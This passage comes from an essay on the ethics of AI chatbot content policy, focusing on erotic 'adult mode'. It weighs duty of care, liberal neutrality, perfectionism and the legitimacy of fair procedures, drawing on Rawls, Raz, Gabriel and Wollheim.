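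The requirement of care is the most demanding. If a developer lets people rely on an assistant for something as basic as love or company, it takes on a duty to reduce the harm when it withdraws the service. OpenAI therefore couldn't treat adult mode as an experiment it was free to end overnight. This duty is easier to defend than a general ban, because it follows from what the developer itself has encouraged.

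Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with human relationships have limits. A chatbot can't really care for anyone, and some people want one precisely because it isn't human. The researchers also worked from Western ethical traditions. But their approach can identify faults that a vote would miss. If a company exploits lonely people, a majority in favour of its product doesn't make the exploitation acceptable.

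### Is any policy neutral?

Each of the three policies favours someone, even if the company hopes to avoid taking sides. Refusing erotic chat satisfies people who think it is wrong, and they give up nothing, while Carol goes without. Allowing it by default satisfies people who want explicit scenes but may surprise people who don't. Letting each user turn it on or off still favours Carol, because Dennis objected to the company selling it, not to seeing it himself.

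Liberals reply that neutrality concerns a policy's reasons, not its effects. Rawls thought no government could affect every way of life equally, so he asked only that it not set out to favour one. By this standard, a company can neutrally offer a switch for erotica if its reason is that adults disagree about erotica, not that erotica is good for them. It can also neutrally refuse to offer one if its only reason is that age checks fail too often. Either policy can therefore be neutral, depending on the company's reasons for it.

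Outsiders can test whether a company's stated reason for a restriction is the real one by looking at how it treats similar cases. In Novelcrafter's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 was stricter about sex than about other adult material. If OpenAI's reason is that minors might see adult fiction, it should explain why it is less strict about graphic violence.

Perfectionists think institutions should help people live well rather than aim for neutrality. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that freedom is valuable because it lets people choose between good ways of living, so a government may encourage the good ones, preferably without force. A developer has less power than a government to force anyone. It is also bound to influence its users' habits, and a perfectionist would ask why what sells should determine how.

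Gabriel gives this view some support. He thinks people disagree less about wellbeing than about moral theory, and that common accounts of wellbeing include health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. That is enough to justify a chatbot that encourages a user to sleep and see her friends, but it doesn't settle whether she may read an explicit story. A Catholic perfectionist would say the story damages her, while a liberal one might value it as part of an adult's imaginative life. A developer that wanted to promote good lives would have to choose between these views, and a company that earns money from its users' attention is a poor judge of which is right. Perfectionism is therefore a good reason to build products that don't harm sleep or friendship, but a weak basis for a company's rules about sex.

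### When a fair procedure gives the wrong answer

People also disagree about procedures. Carol may say that nobody should vote on what she reads, while Dennis may trust moral teachers more than a random sample of the public. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts approaches that let the people affected set the rules with those that defer to ethics experts. A company that held a public vote on which approach to use would already have chosen the first. Even so, two people who will never agree about erotica may both object to a decision made in secret by people who profit from it.

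People who accept a procedure may still find that it decides against them. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one, using the example of a criminal trial. We can accept a verdict of "not guilty" from a fair trial even if we believe that the defendant did it. A right decision can also lack legitimacy. In the 1990s, many American insurers refused to pay for bone marrow transplants for breast cancer because the treatment was unproven. Patients thought the companies were protecting their profits, and in 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against one insurer. Trials later found that the treatment generally worked no better than ordinary chemotherapy, so the insurers had been right about the evidence, but few patients had trusted them to decide.

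Rawls distinguished procedures by whether there is a right answer apart from the procedure. In a trial there is, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. Any outcome of a fair bet is fair, since no separate right answer exists. Carol and Dennis both think the question about erotic text has a right answer, as a trial does. A company that called its policy right merely because it had followed a good process would be treating the question like a bet. The company can claim only that it chose its policy fairly and that the losing side should tolerate the result for now.

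The philosopher Richard Wollheim noticed in 1962 that accepting such a result seems paradoxical. An employee who opposes erotic chat but accepts losing a fair vote on it seems to believe both that the company should refuse to offer it and that the company should offer it. She can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing what would be best from what the company may do after a fair decision. She can keep arguing for refusal, and if she thinks the product is seriously wrong, she may decline to work on it.

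Some results are too bad for any procedure to justify. In 1987, when most people in Britain still condemned gay sex, even a fair consultation might well have produced a chatbot that refused to write love stories about two men. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. A company can guard against this by protecting some rights from any vote and setting a date to reconsider the rest. But in 1987 a company guided by public opinion would probably not have protected equal treatment of gay and straight couples, which would have needed that protection most.
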